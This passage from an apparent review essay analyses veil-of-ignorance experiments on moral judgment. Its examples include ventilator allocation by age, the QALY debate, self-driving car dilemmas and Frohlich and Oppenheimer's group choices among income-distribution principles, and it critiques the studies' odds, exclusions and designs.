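The abstract reports 1,276 participants for Study 2, but that was the researchers' target, and they analysed data from 1,256. Both differences are statistically significant. Participants also rated acceptability on a scale, and the difference in ratings was clear in Study 2 but just short of significance in Study 1.

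### The change by age

Study 1 had only 28 participants over 60, so the researchers compared age groups in Study 2 alone.

| Age | Control group | Veil group | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65.8% of 292 | 61.8% of 199 | −4 |
| 31–59 | 47.4% of 399 | 60.6% of 256 | +13 |
| 60 and over | 32.9% of 73 | 62.2% of 37 | +29 |

Without the veil, young people were twice as likely as people over 60 to approve of saving the younger patient. With it, approval was almost the same in all three age groups. The veil group included very few older people, of whom 62.2% approved (95% confidence interval: 46% to 76%). Even so, the veil's effect differed significantly between the oldest and youngest groups.

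The overall rise of eight points is therefore an average of very different changes across age groups. About seven of those points come from the middle-aged, because they made up half the sample. The same study would probably have found no effect among students and might have found a very large one in a retirement home.

The older groups moved to roughly where the youngest already were, whereas the two groups in Kriss and colleagues' study moved toward each other and converged. If young people also favour their own side, a veil that only removed the effect of personal stakes should have lowered their approval noticeably, but it fell by an insignificant four points.

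One way to account for this is that the veil did both things at once. Suppose that a stake raises young people's approval and lowers older people's by the same amount *s*, and that the veil removes the stake and also adds a push *p* at every age. Then

$$p - s = -4, \qquad p + s = 29$$

which gives a push of about 13 points and a stake worth about 17. People aged 31 to 59, if they have no strong stake either way, should rise by the push alone, and they did rise by 13. The fit is neat, but another account fits the same three numbers. Perhaps young people were never biased, reluctance to pass over the older patient grows with age, and the veil removed only that reluctance. In that case there was no general push.

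Judgments from people without a stake could help decide between these accounts. The 2019 footbridge result supports the idea that the veil pushes judgments, because approval rose even though participants had no stake to cancel. A survey about newborns points the other way. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) asked 109 adults which of two critically ill infants should get the last intensive care bed. In two scenarios, participants also chose a policy while imagining that one of the infants would be their own future child, without knowing which. When one infant faced moderate disability and the other severe disability, 80% chose the infant with the better outlook in the ordinary version and 77% behind the veil. When the chances of survival were 60% and 20%, the figures were 93% and 89%.

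Neither difference was significant, but this is only weak evidence against a general push. Approval was already so high that it had little room to rise, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect a shift of 20 points, which is more than the push in the ventilator case would be. The survey also counted the veiled answers, whereas the ventilator studies counted the moral judgments that came afterwards.

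Age may also not have given the participants a stake. Nobody in the study was waiting for a ventilator, and older people may care more about respecting a queue. The researchers could not assign ages at random to rule this out. They attribute the disappearance of the age gap to the removal of self-serving bias. This is plausible, but the gap could also have closed because older people were given a good argument they had not considered before.

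### What people wanted behind the veil

Some of the selfish answers are hard to explain, which matters for both accounts. Behind the veil, saving the younger patient gives you an even chance of dying at 65 or at 80, while saving the older one gives you an even chance of dying at 25 or at 80. Anyone who prefers a longer life should choose to save the younger patient, however they feel about risk. Yet 23% of the veil group in Study 2 did not want the doctor to do so, and the answers varied with participants' age.

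| Age | Wanted the younger patient saved, from self-interest | Then found it morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 82.9% | 61.8% |
| 31–59 | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| 60 and over | 62.2% | 62.2% |

If participants had set their own age aside, the first column should not have varied like this. Some older people may have found it hard to imagine being 25 again, or may have refused to answer a question about life and death selfishly. Whatever the reason, the age groups disagreed behind the veil and agreed after leaving it. One would expect the reverse if the veil hid their ages and the effect then carried over.

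The youngest group's answers also help show whether people change their moral answer just to match their selfish one, which the 2019 experiments left open. If they do, approval should have risen most among the young, 83% of whom had just asked for the younger patient to be saved. But approval in this group didn't rise at all, and at least a fifth of the group wanted the younger patient saved and then declined to call that choice acceptable. A wish to be consistent may still have influenced some of the older participants, but it cannot have affected everyone equally.

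### How many people the researchers excluded

All the figures for the ventilator case so far leave out people who failed a comprehension question. According to the paper's breakdown by age, the researchers excluded 117 of the 881 people in Study 2's control group (13%) and 405 of the 897 in its veil group (45%). They excluded half of the people over 60 in the veil group, 37 of 74.

The veil group had to answer two comprehension questions and the control group only one, but two questions as easy as the control group's would have excluded only about 25% of participants. The veiled version itself must therefore have confused many people, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use it with raters.

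Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with everyone included. In Study 1, approval was 54.1% in the control group and 62.9% in the veil group. In Study 2, it was 52.6% and 60.9%, almost the same difference as before. The results by age group changed more.

| Age, with everyone included | Control group | Veil group | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 64.7% of 329 | 63.4% of 339 | −1 |
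| 31–59 | 47.4% of 470 | 59.9% of 484 | +12 |
| 60 and over | 32.9% of 82 | 55.4% of 74 | +22 |

Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, so these figures are safer to rely on. They show an eight-point gap between the youngest and oldest people in the veil group, where the earlier table showed none. The gap is not statistically significant, but 74 older people are too few to rule it out. The researchers' statement that the veil "completely eliminated" self-serving bias among older participants is therefore too strong, although the veil still had a large effect, reducing the age gap from 32 points to 8.

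In the full figures, of the 37 older people who failed a question, 18 (49%) approved of saving the younger patient, compared with 33% of the older control group. The numbers are small, so this is only a hint that the veil may have influenced even people who did not fully understand it.

### The earlier dispute over life years

In the 1990s, the philosophers John Harris and Peter Singer argued about a very similar case, health services' use of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to compare the benefits of treatments. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. Harris objected that this puts disabled people in double jeopardy, because their condition lowers their quality of life and the low score then weakens their claim to life-saving treatment for something else.

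Singer and three colleagues answered with a veil-of-ignorance argument. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* describes their example, in which Otto and Richard need the same donor heart. Otto would live another 20 years with it and Richard another 38. Singer's group argued that rational egoists who did not know which man they were would want the heart to go where it did the most good. For someone equally likely to be either man, giving the heart to Richard yields ½ × 38 = 19 expected years, while tossing a coin yields ¼ × 20 + ¼ × 38 = 14.5, according to the Pomona notes.

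Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in going on living, however long they have left. He also doubted the whole method, since people behind a veil might agree to something unjust, such as slavery. As Arora and colleagues summarise his position, cautious people behind the veil would choose at random to reduce their risk of the worst outcome, death. But someone equally likely to be Richard or Otto faces a one-half risk of death whether the heart goes to Richard or to the winner of a coin toss. The toss makes a difference only to people who know who they are, because it raises Otto's chance from zero to one half. Harris's case for the coin is therefore better understood as a claim about what Otto can demand when he knows he is Otto than as advice to a cautious, self-interested person behind the veil.

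Participants in the ventilator studies could not choose a coin toss. Some might have wanted to, but probably not many, because the patients' life expectancies differed so much. In the survey about newborns, two thirds of respondents chose to toss a coin when one infant would live 40 years and the other 41, but most chose the infant who would live longer when the difference was larger.

The ventilator case also cannot show whether people were following Harsanyi's averaging or Rawls's maximin. Saving the younger patient produces lifespans of 65 and 80 years, and saving the older produces 25 and 80, so saving the younger gives both the higher average and the higher minimum. Harris's worry about disability suggests a case where the two rules conflict. *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, a recent article on Britain's National Health Service that presses the double-jeopardy objection, uses 0.7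 as an example score for a year with a moderate disability. Suppose that two 40-year-olds need the same treatment and would live to 80 with it. One has always been in full health, and the other has had a condition with that score since birth.

| Case | Who gets the treatment | Lifetime totals | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator (years) | The 25-year-old | 80 and 65 | 72.5 | 65 |
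| Ventilator (years) | The 65-year-old | 25 and 80 | 52.5 | 25 |
| Disability (QALYs) | The healthy patient | 80 and 28 | 54 | 28 |
| Disability (QALYs) | The disabled patient | 40 and 56 | 48 | 40 |

In the second case, averaging favours the healthy patient, and maximin applied to whole lives favours the disabled one. *The double jeopardy objection to QALYs* (2014) defends choosing the healthy patient by arguing that this prefers the treatment with the greater benefit and does not count worse-off people for less. That may answer the charge of disrespect, but it does not answer the view that whoever has had the worse life should come first. Unlike the ventilator studies, an experiment with this pair of patients could show which rule people follow behind the veil.

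### Less selfish but further apart

After veil-of-ignorance reasoning, the three age groups in the ventilator study approved of saving the younger patient at similar rates, but nearly four in ten people in each group still thought it unacceptable. A veil can make groups' approval rates more similar without making individuals agree. It could even increase disagreement among individuals if self-interest had led them to the same choice.

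Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, tested this idea with 640 people in Bonn, mostly students. Half of them played the "dictator", who made 36 choices about money for themselves and a passive recipient. In each, the dictator could keep all their tokens or give up ten. Depending on the choice, giving up ten either added to the recipient's money or destroyed some of it. For example, a dictator with 110 tokens could give up ten to raise the recipient from 120 to 204, which increased the total but made the two less equal. In another choice, a dictator with 90 tokens could give up ten to cut the recipient from 180 to 96, which made the two more equal but reduced the total by 94.

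Some participants first went through all 36 choices and said which option was morally right, before they knew whether they would be dictator or recipient. They then learned their roles and played for real money. Kurschilgen's model treats each choice as a compromise between profit, what other people do and the person's own ideal. If two people have ideals *x* and *y*, and each gives their ideal a share *w* of the total weight, their choices differ by

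$$|a_X - a_Y| = w\,|x - y|$$

Anything that makes people take their ideals more seriously raises *w*, so it makes them less selfish and widens the distance between them.

The results fit this prediction. Dictators gave up 37 tokens on average if they had not answered the moral question and 71 if they had. Polarisation, which Kurschilgen measured as the spread of choices when the dictator was the poorer player, rose by a third, from 33 tokens to 44. Both effects were about as large among participants who had seen how earlier dictators chose, so knowing that most others had been selfish did not reduce the polarisation.

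The moral opinions from behind the veil were even more spread out. Of the dictators who gave them, 47% favoured the larger total, 18% favoured the poorer player, 18% favoured equality even if it was wasteful, and 14% thought it right to take the most profitable option. They became more selfish once real money was involved, but mostly kept the same ideal. Much of the added polarisation was between men and women. After the moral question, men's choices moved towards the larger total, while women's moved towards equality and helping the poorer player.

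Kurschilgen's veil differs from the one in the ventilator studies because participants said what was right rather than what they would want for themselves. No participants answered the moral question after learning their roles, so the question alone, without the veil, might have produced the whole effect. The dictators could also see their earlier opinions on the screen as they chose, which may have encouraged them to stick to them.

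## How odds, information and order change the result: self-driving car studies

Psychologists have used scenarios about self-driving cars to vary what people know about their own place in an accident. Some small changes to these scenarios have had large effects on people's answers.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that can save pedestrians only by killing their own passenger. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in another survey only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one.

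Participants were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. One survey asked how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member, although people still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs. They gave the program that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in their own.

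Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. A law requiring cars to minimise deaths could remove the temptation, but participants disliked the idea. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If the law kept people in ordinary cars that crash more often, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, a 2023 study, also found a gap between how people want cars designed and which ones they would buy.

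### Adding the pedestrian's point of view

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that Bonnefon's participants had imagined the crash only from inside the car, although people who buy these cars are also pedestrians at other times. The researchers therefore wrote a second version of the scenario, in which "you could be the sole passenger" or "you could be one of the 10 pedestrians", and compared it with a version in which the participant is the passenger.

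They ran three experiments with 300 people each. In the first two, half the participants read about a stranger in place of themselves. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to program the car to swerve, which kills the passenger, and to stay on course, which kills the ten pedestrians. The researchers subtracted the second rating from the first, so a positive score favours saving the pedestrians. Participants also divided an imaginary £50,000 between the two kinds of car, and the researchers again took the difference. The third experiment replaced the budget with ratings of how willing people were to buy each car and to ride in it.

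| Preference for the car that swerves | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating, experiment 1 | 1.21 | 5.00 |
| Moral rating, experiment 2 | 1.14 | 4.53 |
| Money, experiment 1, participant in the scenario | −£10,040 | £30,027 |
| Money, experiment 1, stranger in the scenario | £10,640 | £32,813 |
| Money, experiment 2, participant in the scenario | −£5,973 | £28,360 |
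| Money, experiment 2, stranger in the scenario | £11,307 | £30,813 |
| Willingness to buy, experiment 3 | −1.09 | 2.86 |
| Willingness to ride, experiment 3 | −1.27 | 2.90 |

The effects are large. People who imagined themselves as the passenger put more money into the car that would protect them, while people who might have been on the road put far more into the car that would save the pedestrians.

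Adding the pedestrian's role probably raised the moral ratings by drawing attention to the people on the road, whom the passenger-only version mentions only as the group about to be hit. It did not raise them by removing the participant's own stake, because the ratings were about as low when participants read about a stranger in the car, and so had nothing to lose, as when they were the passenger. Their own stake did affect how they allocated money. In the first experiment, with only the passenger's role on offer, people gave the swerving car about £10,000 less of the budget when their own life was at stake than when a stranger's was, and adding the pedestrian's role almost closed that gap.

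The new wording may not remove the social dilemma, though Martin and her co-authors believe it does. A car's program protects its owner only while the owner is inside. When the owner is walking, the car that might hit them is nearly always someone else's. A purely selfish person should therefore buy the car that protects its owner, however much they walk, and hope that everyone else buys the other kind. This is easy to miss in the scenario, which has only one car that the participant may be riding in or standing in front of. People may have answered the buying question as if choosing one program for all cars.

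An earlier commentary by the same group, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed asking people separately which cars they would buy and which they would want others to buy. Those questions would have tested this explanation, but the 2021 experiments did not ask both.

### Which odds participants had in mind

Martin and her co-authors also present their wording as a better veil than the one in the 2019 experiments, where the aggregate-welfare choice was also the selfish one because it gave a 9 in 10 chance of living. They are right that the two choices coincided in the veiled question, but the 2019 result was the moral judgment that participants made afterwards. They also call the choice "risk-averse", but people who like taking risks would prefer the better chance of living too. Risk aversion would matter only if there were an outcome in between, such as a program that left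 all ten people injured but alive. Cautious people might then choose the certain injury, while people more willing to take risks might choose the swerve.

Martin and her co-authors intended their version to make the two roles equally likely, so that self-interest would favour neither program. They conclude that people favoured saving the larger number even without a selfish reason.

But the scenario never stated that the chances were even. It told participants that they "could be" the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, and left the odds to them. Someone who counted heads would find eleven people, ten of them on the road, and a 10 in 11 chance of being saved by the swerve. That is almost exactly the advantage that Martin's group criticised. In general, if *q* is the chance of being the passenger, then

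$$P(\text{live} \mid \text{swerve}) = 1 - q, \qquad P(\text{live} \mid \text{stay}) = q$$

and swerving is the selfish choice whenever *q* is below one half. Only participants who settled on exactly one half had no selfish reason to prefer either program.

Having participants read about a stranger does not fully solve the problem, because anyone who wants the best for the stranger faces the same odds on the stranger's behalf. The experiments do not tell people to be selfish, and they ask directly for a moral judgment, so it would be too dismissive to attribute the whole effect to self-interest, but they cannot rule out that explanation. A simple test would be to tell some participants that they have an even chance of each role and others that they have an even chance of being each person.

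### A third way for the car to behave

When participants can choose between only two programs, the worst-off person dies either way, so they cannot show that they want to protect that person. Bruno and colleagues added a third program to make this possible. In their first study, 239 Italian participants considered a car carrying one passenger, with three pedestrians in its way. The researchers labelled the options Behaviour 1, 2 and 3 and showed each person's chance of survival, without describing what the car would do.

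| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-protective | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Aggregate-welfare | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% | 1% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% | 38% |

Adding up each row gives the expected number of survivors, which is 2.98 for the aggregate-welfare option, 2.08 for the maximin option and 2 for the passenger-protective option. The maximin figure is much closer to the passenger-protective one, although Bruno's team describes it as just below the aggregate-welfare figure. Choosing maximin over aggregate welfare means nearly one more death on average, but it gives everyone at least a 38% chance of survival.

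The paper reports telling participants that they had "even odds" of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. The scenario it quotes contains no number, only that "YOU could be" the passenger "OR" one of the three pedestrians. If each of the four people is equally likely, the averages in the table are the participant's own chances of living, and the aggregate-welfare option is best by a wide margin. If the two roles are equally likely, the sums come out very differently:

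$$\text{Passenger-protective: } \tfrac{1}{2}(99) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1+1+99}{3} \approx 66\%$$

$$\text{Aggregate-welfare: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(99) = 50\%$$

$$\text{Maximin: } \tfrac{1}{2}(42) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{38+38+90}{3} \approx 49\%$$

Now the selfish choice is the car that protects its passenger, because the third pedestrian survives under that option too. The selfish choice switches to this car when the chance of being the passenger passes 40%. Bruno and his co-authors write that even odds made selfish decisions impossible, but on both readings one option gives the chooser a clearly better chance of surviving.

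Maximin is never the selfish choice, whatever the chance of being the passenger. It isn't the cautious choice either, because the chooser can only live or die. If someone is equally likely to be any of the four people, choosing maximin lowers their own chance of living from 74.5% to 52%. With money, a selfish person may choose the highest minimum for fear of ending up poor. That motive makes no sense here, so a maximin choice is better evidence that the person cares how the risk is shared. It is not conclusive, because some participants may have treated the percentages like sums of money, or dreaded being the one person with a 1% chance of living. Simple confusion is less likely, because all of them had passed two questions about percentages and proportions.

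### Naming the roles

Each participant in the first study made the choice three times, with more information each time. At first, the columns of the table were labelled "unknown character". The second time, they were labelled as passenger and pedestrians, but participants didn't know which one they were. The third time, participants also knew their own role.

Bruno and his colleagues call the unlabelled version a Rawlsian thick veil and the labelled one Harsanyi's thin veil. They therefore expected more maximin choices when the columns were unlabelled and more aggregate-welfare choices when they were labelled, but found the opposite. They use these terms loosely, since Rawls's thick veil hides facts about a whole society, whereas participants here knew all about the accident.

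| Choice | Unlabelled | Roles named | Participant is the passenger | Participant is a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-protective | 3.8% | 6.3% | 28.3% | 5.0% |
| Aggregate-welfare | 63.6% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 72.3% |
| Maximin | 32.6% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 22.7% |

Naming the roles cut the aggregate-welfare share by almost 12 percentage points, even though the survival figures were identical in every version. Self-interest explains little of this drop. If participants had taken "even odds" to mean an even chance of each role, the labels would have let them work out that protecting the passenger was best for them, and they should have switched to that option. But the passenger option gained only six people overall, while maximin gained 22.

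The researchers suggest that the labels made people favour a more "democratic" distribution of risk, but this describes the change more than it explains it. One possible reason is that people see a 1% chance for an unknown character as only a number in a table, but think of a car killing the person it is carrying when the 1% chance is the passenger's. The label may also have made people think about what a car owes its passenger, or who should bear the risk when traffic lights fail, as they do in this story.

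Revealing the participant's own role had a much larger effect. Each participant in the pedestrian's position was one of the two people directly in the car's path, and 72% of them chose the aggregate-welfare option, which gave them a 99% chance of living. Only 27.5% of passengers chose it, since it gave them a 1% chance. Even so, most passengers did not choose the option that would have given them a 99% chance. The largest group chose maximin, which gave them a 42% chance.

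Other researchers have found the same mixture of self-protection and restraint. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, by Frank and colleagues, reports that across seven studies and more than ten thousand decisions, people tended to protect the person whose role they had been asked to imagine. But Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, point out that most of Frank's participants favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. These were survey answers, so participants risked nothing by choosing to sacrifice themselves.

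### The order of the questions

The first study always showed the unlabelled table before the labelled one, so some people may have moved towards maximin because they were considering the same figures a second time, rather than because of the labels. Bruno's team ran a second study in which 76 people saw the versions in random order, with two scenarios for each kind of veil.

| Choice in Study 2 | Unlabelled | Roles named |
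|---|---|---|
| Passenger-protective | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Aggregate-welfare | 46.1% | 38.4% |
| Maximin | 50.7% | 57.0% |

When the roles were named, participants again made fewer aggregate-welfare choices and more maximin choices, but the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that revealing the information step by step matters. They may be right, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect of naming the roles. It therefore doesn't show that the order of the information caused the original difference.

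The rise in maximin from 33% to 51% in the unlabelled version is harder to explain, because both studies showed people the same kind of table. Random order could have contributed, but the second study also gave each person eight scenarios and recruited unpaid volunteers through social networks, whereas the first used paid participants. These changes could have contributed too.

The researchers reasonably object that, under their own random order, people who have just been told they are about to be run over may not forget it when they next go behind a veil. A fixed order avoids that problem but mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of repetition. Showing each person only one version would avoid both problems but would require many more participants.

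The second study shows the effect of stakes more clearly because participants who knew their role were always pedestrians, so the researchers could change what they stood to lose without changing the label. These participants favoured the aggregate-welfare option in 64% of answers when it would save them and in 26% when it would sacrifice them. The gap between passengers and pedestrians in the first study was therefore probably due mainly to who would die, rather than to sympathy with people in cars or on foot.

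### Details with smaller effects

The group that devised the two-role wording found that it still had an effect in later experiments. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios*, compared it with the passenger-only wording in three more experiments. The preference for saving the pedestrians was 2.2 to 2.7 points stronger when participants could be in either role, compared with 3.4 to 4.1 points stronger in 2021. The new scenarios again did not state the odds.

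Two of the new experiments also varied what the car would do if nobody intervened. In some versions it was already heading for the pedestrians, and in others it was heading for the barrier and would have to swerve to hit them. This made no significant difference to the ratings of either program, even though many people think it worse to cause a death than to allow one.

Adding an unrelated anagram task did change the result. Participants who had read the passenger-only version became more favourable to saving the pedestrians, and the advantage of the two-role wording shrank to about 1.3 points. The reason is unclear, but the effect suggests that opinions formed by considering only the passenger's position are not very firm.

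Knowing one's own role affected choices more than any other detail these studies varied. It moved the share of aggregate-welfare choices by 45 points in Bruno's first study and 38 in the second. Naming the roles while hiding the participant's own moved that share by at most 12 points, and repetition may explain some of that. The list of options also matters. Maximin made up between 33% and 57% of the veiled choices, and a survey with two options would probably have counted many of those as support for the larger total. None of these experiments compared an even chance of being each person with an even chance of having each role, although in Bruno's table that difference alone determines whether a selfish person should save the passenger or the pedestrians.

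## Dividing money without knowing one's share

Bruno and his colleagues could distinguish maximin from saving the most lives only by inventing a car that gave everyone a middling chance of survival. Distinguishing between principles is much easier with money, because incomes vary by degree. An experimenter can write a list on which choosing by the highest average, the highest minimum or a guaranteed floor leads to a different option each time.

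*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gives an example from the best-known experiments of this kind. Each row shows one possible distribution of yearly household income.

| Distribution | High class | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $35,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $23,500 |
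| 3 | $30,000 | $29,000 | $28,000 | $27,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| 4 | $25,000 | $22,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $13,000 | $19,000 |

Distribution 3 has the highest average, and distribution 4 is the maximin choice. Among the distributions that pay everyone at least $10,000, distribution 2 has the highest average. If the floor is $12,000, distribution 1 does. The averages fit a society with 10% of its people in the lowest class, so someone who chooses distribution 3 accepts roughly a 1 in 10 chance of living on $6,000.

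Harm, like money, can come in degrees, and then people do not always prefer the smallest total. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* reports an experiment without a veil, in which 68 people chose between harming one person severely and spreading a larger total harm over a group. They chose to harm the group in 59% of trials, and on average accepted 68 extra seconds of total harm to spare the individual. The contrast between dilemmas and money may therefore depend less on money itself than on whether intermediate outcomes are possible.

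### Five students and a bag of chits

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, put students in groups, normally of five, and gave each student a booklet describing four principles. Maximin represented Rawls's "difference principle", his rule on economic inequalities, and maximising average income represented Harsanyi's view. The other two were compromises that maximised the average subject to either a minimum income (the floor constraint) or a cap on the gap between the richest and the poorest (the range constraint). Students who chose a constraint also had to name a figure for it.

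The students ranked the principles and took a test on them, which many failed at first. Each then chose a principle for each of four tables like the one above, and after each choice drew a chit from a bag to learn their income class. They earned $1 for every $10,000 on the chit, which also listed what they would have earned under the other principles. In the example above, a student who drew the lowest class earned $1.30 under maximin and 60 cents under the highest average.

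Next, the group had to agree on one principle. The researchers told the students that the stakes were now much higher, but did not show them the incomes. The students talked for about 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the researchers picked a distribution that fitted the chosen principle and placed each student in it at random. If not, they picked both the distribution and each student's place in it at random.

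The groups overwhelmingly chose the floor constraint. Paulo and Pölzler note that none chose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report the results for the whole series in their book. By 1992, the series included several variations and a set of groups in Poland.

| Version | Groups | Floor constraint | Highest average | Range constraint | Maximin | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
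| Ordinary stakes, gains | 34 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Ordinary stakes, losses | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High stakes, gains | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High stakes, losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earned income | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 88 | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 78% chose a floor constraint, 12% the highest average and 9% a range constraint. Only one group chose maximin.

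The researchers designed some of the variations to make groups more likely to choose maximin. In the loss versions, they credited each student with $40 and presented the outcomes as deductions from it, expecting the prospect of a loss to draw attention to the worst position. But groups facing losses were, if anything, more likely to choose the highest average. Six of the 22 did, compared with two of the 35 groups that reached a decision about gains. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that fear of loss pushes people towards maximin.

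Another variation removed the word "justice" from the booklet, in case it had prompted students to give high-minded answers. Four of the six groups still chose a floor. The other two chose the highest average, so the wording may have had some influence, but six groups are too few to tell.

### What a floor constraint leaves open

If *F* is the guaranteed minimum, a group that adopts a floor constraint looks for the distribution *x* that achieves

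$$\max_x \; \text{average}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_i x_i \ge F$$

When *F* is very low, every distribution qualifies, so the rule selects the one with the highest average. When *F* equals the highest attainable minimum, the rule selects the same distribution as maximin. Under the instructions, a group that asked for an unattainable floor would also get the distribution with the highest minimum. One student warned that too high a floor would be "kind of like maximizing the floor".

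A floor constraint can therefore fall anywhere between Harsanyi's position and Rawls's, depending on how high the floor is, which must explain some of its popularity. The floor a group chose is more informative than its choice of principle. The North American groups set floors averaging about $11,000, slightly above the $10,000 the researchers treated as a poverty line.

In the example above, a floor of $11,000 selects distribution 1. Compared with the distribution that has the highest average, the group gives up $6,000 of average income to raise the lowest income by $6,000. Maximin would raise the lowest income by another $1,000 and reduce the average by another $1,000. In a second table from the booklet, the same floor selects a distribution with an average of $20,900 and a minimum of $11,000, while maximin selects one with an average of $14,800 and a minimum of $13,000. With the floor,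 the group declines to give up $6,100 of average income to raise the minimum by $2,000, or about three dollars of average income for each extra dollar at the bottom.

The groups were thus closer to Rawls than the near absence of maximin from the results suggests. They gave up a good deal to help the worst-off, but stopped when helping them further would have meant giving up much more.

The booklet may also have made maximin look harsher than it is. Students read in it that under this principle nobody's income can rise unless the lowest incomes rise too. Maximin rules out only gains that lower the minimum, so it allows a raise that leaves the poorest where they are.

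### Poland, Korea and other repetitions

Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa ran the experiment in Warsaw when Poland was under communist rule. Nine groups chose a floor constraint, two chose a range constraint and one chose the highest average. Judging by the number of participants, the only group in the series that chose maximin was also Polish. All seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland too, where the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. North American groups could keep talking, and all reached agreement.

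The Polish groups that chose a floor set it at $19,733 on average, nearly twice the North American figure. No distribution in the North American practice tables had a minimum above $15,000, so applying the Polish floor to those tables would have selected the same distributions as maximin. The two populations agreed much more on the form of the rule than on how much to guarantee the poor.

Paulo and Pölzler count Bond and Park's 1991 study in Korea and the United States among the successful replications, along with later ones by Chan (2005) and by Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013).

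Support for maximin has varied widely across experiments with other designs. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch, 2008) reviews several in which individuals chose alone. In two studies where people chose between imaginary societies, 19% and 20% made choices compatible with maximin. In a 1979 experiment by Curtis, people divided $3 between the high and the low scorer on a motor-skill test. Only 13% followed maximin when they knew their own score, compared with 52% when they did not. In a 1993 study by Mitchell and colleagues, where decisions were unpaid, between 65% and 83% followed maximin.

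Part of this spread probably arises because dividing money more equally reduces the total in some experiments but not in others. Splitting a fixed $3 evenly leaves the total unchanged, so anyone even slightly cautious or egalitarian has a reason to do it. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's tables, raising the minimum usually lowered the average.

### Cautious for oneself or fair to others?

People who vote for an income floor may be afraid of ending up poor themselves, or they may think that nobody should have to be poor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students gave both reasons. One liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty". Another wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

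Caution alone could lead people to choose an income floor. The economists Howe and Roemer showed in 1981 that moderately risk-averse people behind a veil of ignorance would choose a floor with no cap on higher incomes. The philosopher R. M. Hare compared such a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they do not spend everything they have on improving the worst case, as maximin would require.

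If caution were the main motive, the most cautious students should have supported Rawls's maximin principle the most. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey measured caution by asking students how much they would pay for one imaginary lottery ticket and how little they would accept for another. They found only a weak correlation (0.167) in the opposite direction, with students who were more willing to take risks supporting maximin slightly more. Prices for imaginary tickets are a crude measure, so this is modest evidence against caution as the main motive.

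Comparing different people cannot settle the question, because risk aversion and inequality aversion tend to go together. *Biases in choices about fairness* cites theoretical work showing that greater risk aversion implies greater inequality aversion and vice versa, and surveys in which the two are correlated. A better test is to give the same person the same gamble twice, once with somebody else's income at stake and once without.

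Schildberg-Hörisch ran this test in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (2010). The detailed figures here come from her 2008 working paper, published under the name Hörisch. In the experiment, 167 students in Mannheim decided how much of €12 a "dictator" should transfer to a "receiver". Half of every transfer disappeared, so a transfer of *x* left the dictator with 12 − *x* and the receiver with *x*/2.

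Some students knew that they were the dictator. Others decided behind an equal-odds veil, with an even chance of being the dictator or the receiver, and a second person got the other share. In the third version, which everybody played, the student faced the same even chance of the same two amounts, but nobody received the other share. Expected pay in the second and third versions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(12 - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{x}{2} = 6 - \tfrac{x}{4}$$

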